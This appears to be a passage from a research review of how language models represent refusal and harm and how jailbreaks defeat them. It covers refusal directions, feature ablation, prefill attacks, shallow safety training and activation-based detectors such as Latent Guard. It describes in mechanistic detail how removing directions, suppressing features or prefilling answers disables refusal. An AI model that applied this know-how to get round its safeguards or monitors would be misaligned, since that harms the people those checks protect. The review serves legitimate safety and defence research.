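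The 11 kinds of request differ in topic and wording as well as in the reason for refusing. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reduced the differences in topic and wording by writing prompts in sets of four. In a set built from a template that asks how to find a phone number, for example, one prompt names an invented target, so the model should say it doesn't know, and another names a real but sensitive target, so the model should decline for privacy reasons. Each of these two prompts has its own control, a minimally edited version that the model should answer.

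Son and colleagues used 213 sets to calculate one direction for refusals based on missing knowledge and another for refusals based on safety. They tested three models and versions of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.70 and 0.79. Because each direction had its own controls, a shared set of harmless prompts can't explain the similarity. But these values come from the layer where the two directions were most similar, so they are maximums rather than typical values.

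They also split each direction into a shared part, of length 0.92 to 0.95, and a specific part, of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine similarity alone, so they are not further evidence. If two directions have similarity *c*, the shared part has length √((1 + *c*)/2) and the specific part has length √((1 − *c*)/2). For *c* = 0.70, these are 0.92 and 0.39.

In a separate test, a probe trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. So knowledge refusals mostly share whatever distinguishes safety refusals, but a probe for knowledge refusals relies largely on something else.

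Son and colleagues conclude that a model determines whether to refuse before it determines the grounds, because the difference between the two kinds of refusal became pronounced only in the last layers. This order is less certain than the overlap. The probes performed unequally from the early layers on, so those layers already contain at least some information about the kind of refusal. The difference may also grow in the last layers because the model is starting to put it into words.

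### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the single-direction account even for ordinary safety refusals. They used an automated search, rather than a comparison of averages, to find directions that suppress refusal when removed and cause it when added. They found whole families of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative. If there are two basic directions, one pointing right and one pointing up, the cone is the quarter of the plane between them.

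The researchers found cones of directions with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and measuring the attack success rate after removing each one. The lowest success rates were much lower for cones with more dimensions, though the drop was smaller in larger models.

A researcher could find a cone of "refusal directions" in a model that uses only one. Suppose a model refuses when its activation's component along the diagonal *r* = (0.71, 0.71) is at least 6. A harmful request has a component of 10, so its activation is about (7.1, 7.1). Removing the horizontal direction leaves (0, 7.1), whose component along *r* is only 5, so the model answers. Removing the vertical direction also leaves 5, and removing any direction between the two leaves less, so the researcher would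 count all of them as refusal directions.

Removing a direction with similarity *c* to *r* leaves a fraction 1 − *c*² of the original component. With five basic directions equally close to *r*, that fraction is 80%, so if this explanation is right, we would expect weaker results in cones with more dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues did find this, so the cone results alone are consistent with either explanation.

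Their second test is more demanding. Two directions can be at right angles in one layer and still affect each other later on, because the layers in between mix signals. When the researchers removed a direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, the latter also became weaker in later layers. They therefore defined two directions as representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged in every layer.

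They found several directions that were nearly independent, in this sense, of one another and of the difference-in-means direction. Removing any one of them suppressed refusal significantly more than removing a random direction did, though the directions found later had weaker effects. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together kept raising the attack success rate, and removing four raised it more than removing the difference-in-means direction did. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement.

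The combined test is the best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, because if refusal ran through a single direction, the effects of independent removals would have no reason to add up. But the test was on one small model, and the search trained every direction to reproduce the same sample answers and refusals, which the researchers acknowledge may have limited its ability to find distinct mechanisms.

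An automated search could also find directions that block refusal when someone tampers with them but that no prompt affects. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore tested whether added text could weaken the activations along one of the independent directions. It could, which shows that prompts can affect that direction, and the model answered 36% of the harmful requests with such text. However, they had also optimised the text to produce an answer, so the weakened activations may not fully explain why the model answered.

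### Features that stay silent until others are gone

A direction can combine many smaller signals. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate them by rewriting each activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders and 861 harmful requests to look for the features that refusal depends on in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

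They identified 110 such features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Switching them off made Llama answer 70% of the requests and Gemma 33%. However, 77 of the features in Llama and 1,656 of those in Gemma had already been inactive on those requests before being switched off.

Llama answered about 600 requests when Prakash and colleagues switched off the full set of features, but 372 when they left the silent ones alone. For Gemma, the number fell from about 280 to 103. Switching off a silent feature should do nothing, so they conclude that some features stay dormant until others are suppressed, and then take over. They call this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

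Such a backup misleads a researcher who removes one feature at a time. In an invented example, the main feature has a strength of 10 on harmful requests. The backup's strength is 8 minus the main feature's, or zero if that is negative. The model refuses if the two strengths add up to at least 6.

| Switched off | Main feature | Backup feature | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | Refuses |
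| Main feature | 0 | 8 | 8 | Refuses |
| Backup feature | 10 | 0 | 10 | Refuses |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |

Neither removal changes the outcome, so both features look irrelevant. This redundancy is harder to detect than in the attack with parts A and B, where both parts were visible in the prompt. A researcher who lists the active features before removing anything won't find the backup, and so won't test it. To detect the backup, the researcher has to measure activations again after each removal or remove features in groups.

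The control in the Llama and Gemma experiment was reassuring. When Prakash and colleagues switched off the same number of randomly chosen active features, Llama answered none of the requests and Gemma answered five. It is less certain that the dormant features are backups. In Llama, 74% of them became active after the removal, almost all on the special token that marks the start of the text, and many had labels related to punctuation or programming. This activity might be a side effect of damaging the model rather than a second safety mechanism.

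To test this, the researchers raised the strength of the dormant features on harmless requests. When asked about meditation, Gemma called it harmful at low strengths and refused to discuss it at high strengths. Llama only produced garbled text containing the word "no". The evidence for true backups is therefore stronger for Gemma, the model on which switching features off worked less well.

Feature labels don't resolve the question either. Three people matched features to categories of harm using each feature's description and the text that activated it most strongly. Their majority choice agreed with the categories the features had responded to only 13% of the time. Prakash and colleagues also cite work showing that two sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points share barely 30% of their features, so another pair of autoencoders might have produced a different list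 of main and backup features.

### Where the two views predict different results

The strongest argument for the single-direction view is that it allows parts of refusal to be complex. Hundreds of features and several layers might detect different problems with a request, as long as they all contribute to one signal that the rest of the model uses. Removing that signal throughout the model would disable main and backup features alike, whichever of them produced it. This would explain why a simple difference between averages worked on 13 models of very different sizes, and why steering along so many directions has nearly the same effect.

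The hydra effect is compatible with this. Prakash and colleagues chose their initial candidates from the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction, so the backups they found may also act along it. The Llama replication also fits. It removed each layer's own difference-in-means direction from that layer, except in the layer where the direction had worked best, and the attack still succeeded 98% of the time. No single layer was indispensable, but the directions in neighbouring layers may be largely the same.

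On the many-component view, the difference-in-means direction works because it is an average. It overlaps with several separate mechanisms and weakens them all enough to get most requests answered, at least on tests of blunt harmful requests. Refusals that depend on a mechanism it barely overlaps with would survive. This view better explains the independent directions whose effects add up, and the other kinds of refusal that remained in Gemma. It also gives developers a reason to hope that training a model to withstand the loss of one signal could strengthen others.

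| Test | Prediction if refusal uses one shared signal | Prediction if it uses several | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer along directions from different kinds of refusal | Same effect at different strengths | Larger effect on the matching kind | Mostly the same effect, but different reasons given |
| Remove the safety direction | All kinds of refusal fall together | Some kinds survive | On Gemma, 0–15% of safety-related refusals and 34–45% of others survive |
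| Remove further independent directions | No additional effect | Effects add up | Effects add up on one small model |
| Measure backup features once they become active | They act along the same direction | Some act along others | Not yet tested |

Removing the safety direction is a fair test only on requests the model could answer but declines, since no model can perform an impossible task. Matched sets like those of Son and colleagues would be suitable. Researchers could calculate a direction from the safety refusals alone, remove it, and count how many of the matched knowledge refusals remain. If about the same share of safety and knowledge refusals disappears, the shared signal explains most of refusal in that model. A large difference between the shares would have to come from something specific to one kind of refusal, because the topic and wording would be nearly the same.

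The answer could depend on the model's size. The original result covers models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the experiments that complicate it used models with at most 14 billion. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones supported cones with more dimensions, and Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that longer activation vectors leave room for more distinct directions. If that trend continues, a monitor that reads only one direction would miss more of what refusal depends on in a large model than in a small one.

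## Do attacks hide the harm or only block the refusal?

If a model has one signal for harm and another for refusing, an attack could disguise a harmful request so that the model doesn't represent it as harmful. It could also leave the harm signal intact but stop it from producing a refusal. A monitor that reads the harm signal would miss the first kind of attack but catch the second.

### Two positions in the prompt

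Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template that follows it, just before the answer begins. The model has the whole request available at both positions, so any difference must come from the steps in between. Those steps seem to matter, because the models sometimes stopped refusing when the template's closing tokens were missing.

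At each position, the researchers separately averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. These two groups differ in both harm and refusal, so comparing them can't separate the two signals. The researchers therefore took harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, and checked which average each kind was closer to.

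| Misjudged request | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template grouped by how the model responded. The second grouping is expected, since the model chooses the first word of its answer from the activation at the template's last token. The first is more informative because it shows that the model can represent a request correctly and still respond wrongly.

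These were plain requests. For attacks, Zhao, Huang and colleagues gave each prompt a refusal score and a harm score, based on which average it was closer to. Refusal scores were generally negative, meaning the prompts were closer to the average for answered requests, but harm scores stayed high for some types of attack. Those attacks appear to block refusal without hiding the harm.

### A question that separates the signals

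Zhao, Huang and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token of the template. In Llama-2, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two. Random directions in about 4,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine within 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but probably real. The low cosine alone is weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, because directions from different tokens could differ for many reasons.

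Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama-2 and Llama-3 refuse harmless requests. We would expect this if recognising harm leads to refusal, but it means we can't tell the two directions apart by ordinary steering. Separating them required a task in which recognising harm and refusing call for different words.

The reply-inversion task describes what a user wants and asks the model whether the request could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so it has to use a word of agreement to report harm. The table shows the typical results.

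| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful, such as making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Zhao, Huang and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model perceives a request, while the refusal direction triggers words of refusal without reversing the model's judgement. The results support the first claim better than the second. When asked whether a harmless request could cause harm, the model already answered "No", so a push towards "No" would leave the answer unchanged whatever it did to the judgement. On harmful requests, the same push made the model answer "No" even when asked whether making a bomb could cause harm. The simplest explanation is that the refusal direction favours the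 word "No" whatever the question.

A reader of the team's online summary raised the related objection that a model that answers "No" to this question hasn't refused, because refusing means declining to answer. The reader argued that the direction had therefore failed to produce a real refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal. The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction does, which is to produce words that mean refusal in a given context. They accepted that this might be shallower than declining. They said that without the instruction to choose between two words, steering could make the model sometimes decline altogether and sometimes still answer something like "No".

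The objection is a good reason to be careful with the name "refusal direction", but it doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction. A cleaner version of the task would use labels unrelated to agreeing or refusing, such as A and B, and swap their meanings in half of the prompts. If the harmfulness direction still changed the answer to match the labels' meaning, and the refusal direction didn't, the evidence that the two directions are separate would be much more convincing.

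### Does the separation hold in other models?

Several studies from 2026 found similar geometry. *HARC*, which develops a safety-training method, reports the same structure in five model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also found it in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, where the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16. The averages for harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart, so the two groups hardly overlapped.

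The separation can be much weaker. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in English and several Indian languages, and finds that the average scores of harmful and harmless requests were at most 0.95 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves, a random harmful request would score higher than a random harmless one only about 75% of the time. The harm signal was strongest in a middle layer. The change that accompanied refusal grew towards the late layers and was nearly at right angles to the harm signal throughout. The effect of adding the harm signal at layer 10 died out before the output. The model could therefore detect harm in all the languages yet refuse less reliably in some of them.

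The causal evidence has held up less well. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, the reply-inversion result for one model disappeared under matched steering strength and a random-direction control. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed none of the answers to "harmful" and instead pushed them towards "safe". The paper's causal claim rests on a Qwen model, where an earlier failure had come from steering at the wrong strength. Across four models, the paper found that refusal depended on harm in two, though the evidence for one of these, GPT-OSS, is only correlational. Refusal depended on broader moral content in a third model, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

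Kwon also had trouble finding a usable refusal direction. The study used a prefill attack, which places text at the start of the model's answer for the model to continue. Under this attack, Kwon found a direction for separating refusal from compliance that had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to the harmfulness direction. But it ranked a refusal above a compliant answer only about 65% of the time, and adding it restored at most 7% of refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction did restore refusal of harmful requests, but it also triggered refusals of harmless ones. Kwon measured these signals after the answer had begun, so there could still be a clear refusal signal at the end of the template. The results suggest that the signal is harder to isolate once the model is writing.

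The harm signal doesn't seem to come from learning to refuse. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) separated harmful from harmless requests in 12 models of up to 9 billion parameters, including base models and models with refusal removed. These results don't rule out that a classifier partly detects topic or typical phrasing, since any language model has to represent those too.

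### A detector built on the harm signal

If some attacks block refusal but leave the harm signal intact, developers could use that signal to detect those attacks. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by whether the model's activations on it are closer to those for harmful or harmless requests. The model computes these activations anyway, so Latent Guard doesn't need a separate guard model.

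Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated guard model from Meta. They report that Latent Guard was 75% accurate on persuasion attacks that had worked against Qwen2, while Llama Guard was 17.8% accurate. This gap fits the idea that persuasion leaves the harm signal largely intact.

Every prompt in that test was harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Latent Guard wasn't flagging prompts indiscriminately, because it also did better than Llama Guard at recognising harmless requests that the models had refused by mistake. On the other attacks, its accuracy was similar to Llama Guard's or better. However, the attackers had designed these prompts to get past refusal, not past a detector that reads activations, so the 75% score is weak evidence of how Latent Guard would do against an attacker who knows it is there.

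Latent Guard also kept working on a model retrained to accept harmful instructions. The retraining changed the model's behaviour but had little effect on its harm signal.

A detector may still need more than one direction. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of Olmo 3 7B during training, found that different kinds of harm didn't converge on a single direction, although their directions were related. A detector trained mainly on requests about weapons, for example, might miss some requests about fraud.

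### One vector against many attacks

Attacks that look nothing alike could have the same effect inside a model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) tested this with 25 types of attack and 352 harmful prompts on four chat models. For each type that worked well, the researchers compared the model's activations on the same requests with and without the attack, and averaged the difference to get a vector for that attack. They then subtracted this vector from the model's activations as it processed other prompts, including successful attacks of different types.

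Vectors taken from one type of attack also worked well against other types. On Vicuna 13B, the attacks had all succeeded before the intervention. Subtracting one of these vectors lowered their success rate to between 0% and 13%, depending on the vector, while subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 66%. Even a vector from attacks that used meaningless strings of characters stopped attacks written in ordinary prose.

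The attack vectors mostly pointed away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting one is similar to adding that direction. Adding it makes models refuse even harmless requests, so it could stop an attack no matter how that attack worked. In the 2026 version of the paper, Ball and colleagues tested this by removing the harmfulness direction from each attack vector before subtracting it. They also added three Llama models. The table shows the average success rate of previously successful attacks after each intervention.

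| Model | Full attack vector | Vector without its harm component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

(The reduced vectors' results for the last two models are identical down to the standard deviation, which may be a copying error.)

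On every model except MPT 7B, much of the transfer depended on the harm component. But the reduced vectors still did better than random ones, so the attacks must have something else in common. It could be a refusal component, which would again stop attacks of any kind. The intervention also damaged some models. Qwen1.5 14B lost up to 16 percentage points on a general knowledge test.

### Was it harm or refusal that fell?

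Ball and colleagues found that successful attacks reduced the harm signal in most models, which seems to conflict with the finding that some attacks leave it intact. The size of the reduction didn't correspond to how often an attack succeeded. Attacks that hid the request among harmless writing tasks reduced the signal most but weren't the most successful. Another attack, which asked Qwen1.5 14B to play an evil confidant, reduced it much less but worked about 96% of the time.

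Part of the conflict may come from where the researchers measured harm. In the 2024 version, Ball and colleagues calculated their harmfulness direction at the tag that closes the instruction. That tag is part of the template, where Zhao, Huang and colleagues found activations grouped by refusal, so the measured drop in harm could partly have been a drop in refusal. Ball and colleagues recognised this risk and repeated the analysis, averaging over all the tokens in the prompt. The reductions became smaller in every model except MPT 7B, as we would expect if the original measure had mixed the two signals.

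The same problem affects *JailbreakScope*, in which He, Wang and colleagues tested seven attack methods on five Llama and Vicuna models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their probes for harm used the last token of the prompt. On Llama-2-7B, the probes classified attacks based on nested fiction or code as safe in every layer, and some others as safe in early layers but harmful in the last ones. *JailbreakScope* interprets this as different degrees of deception about harm. But when the team translated two of the three probe directions into vocabulary, the safe end corresponded to words such as "Sure" and the harmful end to words such as "cannot". The probes may therefore have detected whether the model was about to comply, rather than whether it represented the request as harmless.

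Their measurements of individual attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) are more useful for comparing attacks. They found one head that contributed strongly to refusal and another that contributed to agreement. In the table, 1 means normal activity, measured on plain harmful requests for the refusal head and on plain harmless requests for the agreement head.

| Prompt given to Llama-2-7B | Agreement head | Refusal head |
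|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Suffix from an automated search (GCG) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Automatically varied templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 | 0.28 |

He and colleagues conclude that all the attacks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement, to different degrees. The effects in the table look less uniform. The automated suffix turned on the agreement head but left the refusal head fully active, while the varied templates mainly quietened the refusal head. Nested fiction quietened the refusal head and also turned on the agreement head.

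He and colleagues also report correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between how safe an attack scored on the probe and how much it changed the two heads. These correlations are partly built into the method, because they identified the heads using words chosen with the probe's direction.

### Why predictions transfer poorly

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Ball and colleagues in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024). They collected 10,800 attempts using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict from the prompt's last token whether an attempt would succeed. On attack methods from the training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

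Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attack methods, trained each probe on nine of them and tested it on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training. They conclude that different methods exploit different features of a prompt.

The probes might also have learned to recognise the methods. Suppose one method succeeds on 90% of requests and another on 10%. A probe that identifies the method can predict success with 90% accuracy without detecting why either works, but it would not help predict success on a new method. Such shortcuts are harder to rule out because so few attacks succeeded. On Llama-3.2-3B, even the best method succeeded on only 14% of requests, or about 42 of the 300.

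Kirch and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the answer fulfilled the harmful request, so vague or incoherent answers counted as failures, as did refusals. A signal could therefore predict refusal perfectly and still predict this kind of success poorly.

Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to change activations on 100 harmful requests that contained no attack, and could make the models more or less likely to comply. This suggests that the probes captured something more general than the individual attacks. They acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes didn't capture.

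### How both results can be true

Ball and colleagues tested whether one intervention stops many attacks. Kirch and colleagues tested whether the signs of success in some attacks predict success in others. An invented model shows how the answer to the first question could be yes while the answer to the second is no. Its refusal signal equals its harm signal minus any block on refusal, and it refuses when the refusal signal is at least 6.

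| Attack | Harm signal | Block on refusal | Refusal signal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | Refuses |
| Disguises the harm | 4 | 0 | 4 | Answers |
| Blocks the refusal | 10 | 6 | 4 | Answers |

Adding 3 to the refusal signal stops both attacks, so an intervention developed on one would transfer to the other. But a probe trained on disguised requests might learn that a low harm signal means the attack will succeed. It would then wrongly predict a refusal for the blocking attack, where the harm signal is 10. This could explain why some probes did worse than guessing. A probe that learned to use the refusal signal would transfer, but the training doesn't ensure that a probe will use that signal.

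The evidence fits different routes to a common result better than a single mechanism for all attacks. To test this, researchers could measure harm at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template for every attack, and train separate probes to predict refusal and useful harmful answers. If attacks differ mainly in their route, refusal probes should transfer to new attacks while harm probes should not. Researchers would also need to test larger models, because apart from GPT-OSS, the models in these comparisons had at most 14 billion parameters.

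### Four successful attacks on Llama-2

Attacks might also change how signals travel through a model without greatly changing the signals themselves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They represented the model's processing as a graph, with features as points and their estimated influence on one another as lines. They compared 30 attack prompts with harmless prompts, measuring how much the strongest paths in each harmless prompt's graph changed under attack.

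This measure of rerouting correlated with attack success (r = 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). Three other measures, including the number of suppressed features, showed no significant correlation. Wagle and colleagues suggest that successful attacks route processing around the model's safety mechanisms.

Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so the correlation depends on the difference between their average value, about 1.18, and the average for the 26 failures, about 0.56. One answer counted as a success opens with "As a responsible and ethical AI language", although the researchers report that it later gives technical content. If that answer were counted as a failure, the correlation would drop to about 0.32 and no longer be statistically significant. All four successful attacks moved from a harmless topic to a related harmful one, so they can't represent attacks in general.

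The choice of comparison is also a problem, and more successful attacks wouldn't fix it. Each attack was compared with a harmless question rather than with the same harmful request without the attack. The measured change therefore combines the effect of asking for something harmful with the effect of the attack.

The study also provides no causal support for rerouting. Wagle and colleagues switched off the three features that had become most active in each successful attack, and the model still didn't refuse in any of the four cases. A larger set of 500 prompt pairs included 42 successful attacks, but it paired harmless and harmful topics that were unrelated, so the graphs had no shared paths to compare and the rerouting score was zero for every pair.

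## Where in the prompt and answer is refusal decided?

Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a signal of harm at the end of a request and a signal of refusal a few tokens later, just before the answer begins. But a model writes its answer one token at a time, so it could also start refusing at any later point. The more often it does this, the less an attacker gains by controlling the first few words of the answer.

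*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found a similar order in a medical test by turning a model's internal states into short texts. While the model was still processing the request, concern about safety appeared in these texts for 11 of the 14 unsafe requests it later refused, and for none of 20 harmless requests. A refusal appeared that early for only 5 of the 14, but for all 14 once the answer began. For six other unsafe requests, the same concern appeared but the model complied. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model can register harm without refusing.

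### How far into an answer does safety training reach?

Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions at each token of an answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the chat model gives each possible next token *y* the probability *P*(*y*), and the base model gives it *Q*(*y*), the divergence is

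*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) ln[*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)].

It is zero when the two models make the same predictions and large when the chat model assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

Suppose an answer can open with only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a harmful answer. The base model gives them probabilities of 10% and 90%, and the chat model gives them 99% and 1%. The divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90), or about 2.22. At a later position, if the base model splits its probability evenly between two words and the chat model splits it 55 to 45, the divergence is only 0.005.

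The two models would normally write different answers, so Qi and colleagues gave both the same text. They took 330 harmful instructions and had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training no longer worked write a harmful answer to each. Both models then read each instruction and its harmful answer, and the researchers compared the models' predictions for the next token at each point in the answer.

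For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence between the chat and base models was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The early divergence is expected, because any model that refuses must differ from its base version there. The low divergence later is better evidence of shallow safety training. It means that once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model predicts the next words much as the base model does, whereas a model that had learned to stop partway through would differ there too.

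If safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer, changing only the opening of a base model's answer should make the model look safe. Qi and colleagues tested this by starting a base model's answers with a refusal phrase and letting it continue. The table shows how often the resulting answers were harmful.

| Start of the answer | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 68.6% | 85.4% |
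| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Text that begins with an apology and a refusal seldom goes on to help, and a base model will reproduce that pattern without any safety training. A model can therefore pass ordinary safety tests after training that teaches it little more than how to begin its answers. The base-model test shows only that this shortcut is possible, and the evidence that real safety training works this way comes from the KL measurements.

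Chat models begin their refusals in very few ways. Llama-2-7B's chat version opened 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that all of this model's refusals in a sample of 50 harmful requests started with the token "I". They built a defence that forces every answer to start with a token that usually opens the model's refusals. The defence substantially reduced harmful output in tests with eight attacks, although "I" can also begin an offer of help.

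Harmful openings have the opposite effect. As Qi and colleagues began the chat models' answers with more tokens from a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to more than 50%. Further training on harmful examples also changed the models' predictions most at the first few tokens. Just six updates of this training raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

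Shallow safety training would also explain why repeating a request can get past a refusal. If the refusal depends on the first one or two tokens, randomly sampling different ones may be enough to prevent it. These measurements come from two models with 7 billion parameters, both several generations old. They also cover only the models' output, so they can't show whether a model that continues a harmful answer still detects that it is harmful.

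### Inside a prefill attack

To find out, Kwon measured activations during a prefill attack that started the model's answer with a short phrase of agreement. The attack removed most refusals, though it worked less well on the two larger models.

| Model | Refused without prefill | Refused with prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% |
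| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% |

Kwon's probe gave each request a harm score at the last token of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average score was 0.975 for requests that the model answered under attack, 0.966 for requests that it refused without the attack, and 0.055 for harmless requests.

The harm signal could not have changed, because these models process text from left to right and text added after the request has no effect on the activations at the request. The result is informative because the model wrote a harmful answer even though the signal was strong. A prefill attack therefore cannot affect a monitor that reads the request, but an attack that rewords the request can. Kwon's probe also depended on the style of its training data. It gave harmful requests from AdvBench an average score of 0.97, but those from XSTest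 only 0.49.

The harm signal still had some influence when the prefill was milder. The model then refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and the probe scored a refused request higher than an answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted refusal no better than chance.

Kwon then added the harmfulness direction to the activations at different positions in the answer, to see where it could bring refusal back. The positions covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens.

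| Where Kwon added the direction | Share of harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| First generated position only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole stretch | 41% |

The second half contributed almost nothing, since the model already refused a few percent of requests under the attack alone. The first half covers only the prefill and about seven generated tokens. When Kwon left out the prefill and added the direction to the generated tokens alone, the model refused at most 3% of requests. The effect therefore depends on changing activations at the words the attacker supplied, and the model refuses many more requests if the change continues into the words just after them.

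### Which of these effects are specific to refusal?

Any large disturbance might stop a model from giving a harmful answer. In one test, Kwon replaced the activation at the start of the answer with the average activation for harmful requests, and the model refused every time. But it also refused every time when the replacement came from harmless requests. Without that second test, a study could easily have reported that the replacement fully restored refusal.

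Adding the harmfulness direction did better against its control. In the main test it brought refusals to 48%, while random directions of the same length averaged 14%. The random directions varied widely, however, and some reached 60%. When Kwon calculated the harmfulness direction from one set of requests and tested it on another, it produced 42% refusals, compared with 13% for random directions.

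A more effective intervention used the difference between the model's average activations when it refused normally and when it complied under attack. Adding this difference to the early part of new answers under attack raised refusals from about zero to 74%, while a random change of the same size produced no refusals. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The model's full state while refusing evidently contains something that the harmfulness direction lacks.

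Kwon also tested whether the answer keeps depending on the prefill after the model has started writing, by cutting the attention from the first few generated tokens to the prefill. As a control, Kwon cut the same total amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. The table shows how often the output contained harmful instructions.

| Model | No cut | Attention to prefill cut | Other attention cut |
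|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat version | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base version | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models depended on the prefill just as the chat model did, even though neither base model had any safety training for the prefill to defeat. So the attack seems to work mainly through language models' ordinary tendency to continue what they have started. The same tendency made Qi and colleagues' base models look safe when their answers began with an apology.

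Safety training did affect how the model answered once the attention was cut. The chat model's refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% in the control. When its probability of complying fell, about eight times as much of the lost probability moved to refusal words as in the base model. Most of the attacked requests still did not get a refusal, so early attention to the prefill is only one of the ways the prefill affects the answer.

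Kwon ran the full set of experiments on only two models, the larger with 3.8 billion parameters. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, cutting attention reduced harmful content but didn't clearly bring back refusals. Kwon counted refusals with a fixed list of phrases, which could have counted evasive answers as compliance, but in a check of 48 attacked answers without a refusal phrase, 45 contained coherent harmful material.

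### One attack traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

A prefill attack requires control over the model's answer, which chat users normally don't have. Some prompts have a similar effect because they lead the model to write its own harmful opening. Anthropic's researchers traced one such attack on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The prompt hid a weapon's name in the initials of a harmless-looking phrase, and asked the model to put the letters together and explain how to make the weapon. The model wrote the word, started to explain, and then refused at the start of the next sentence.

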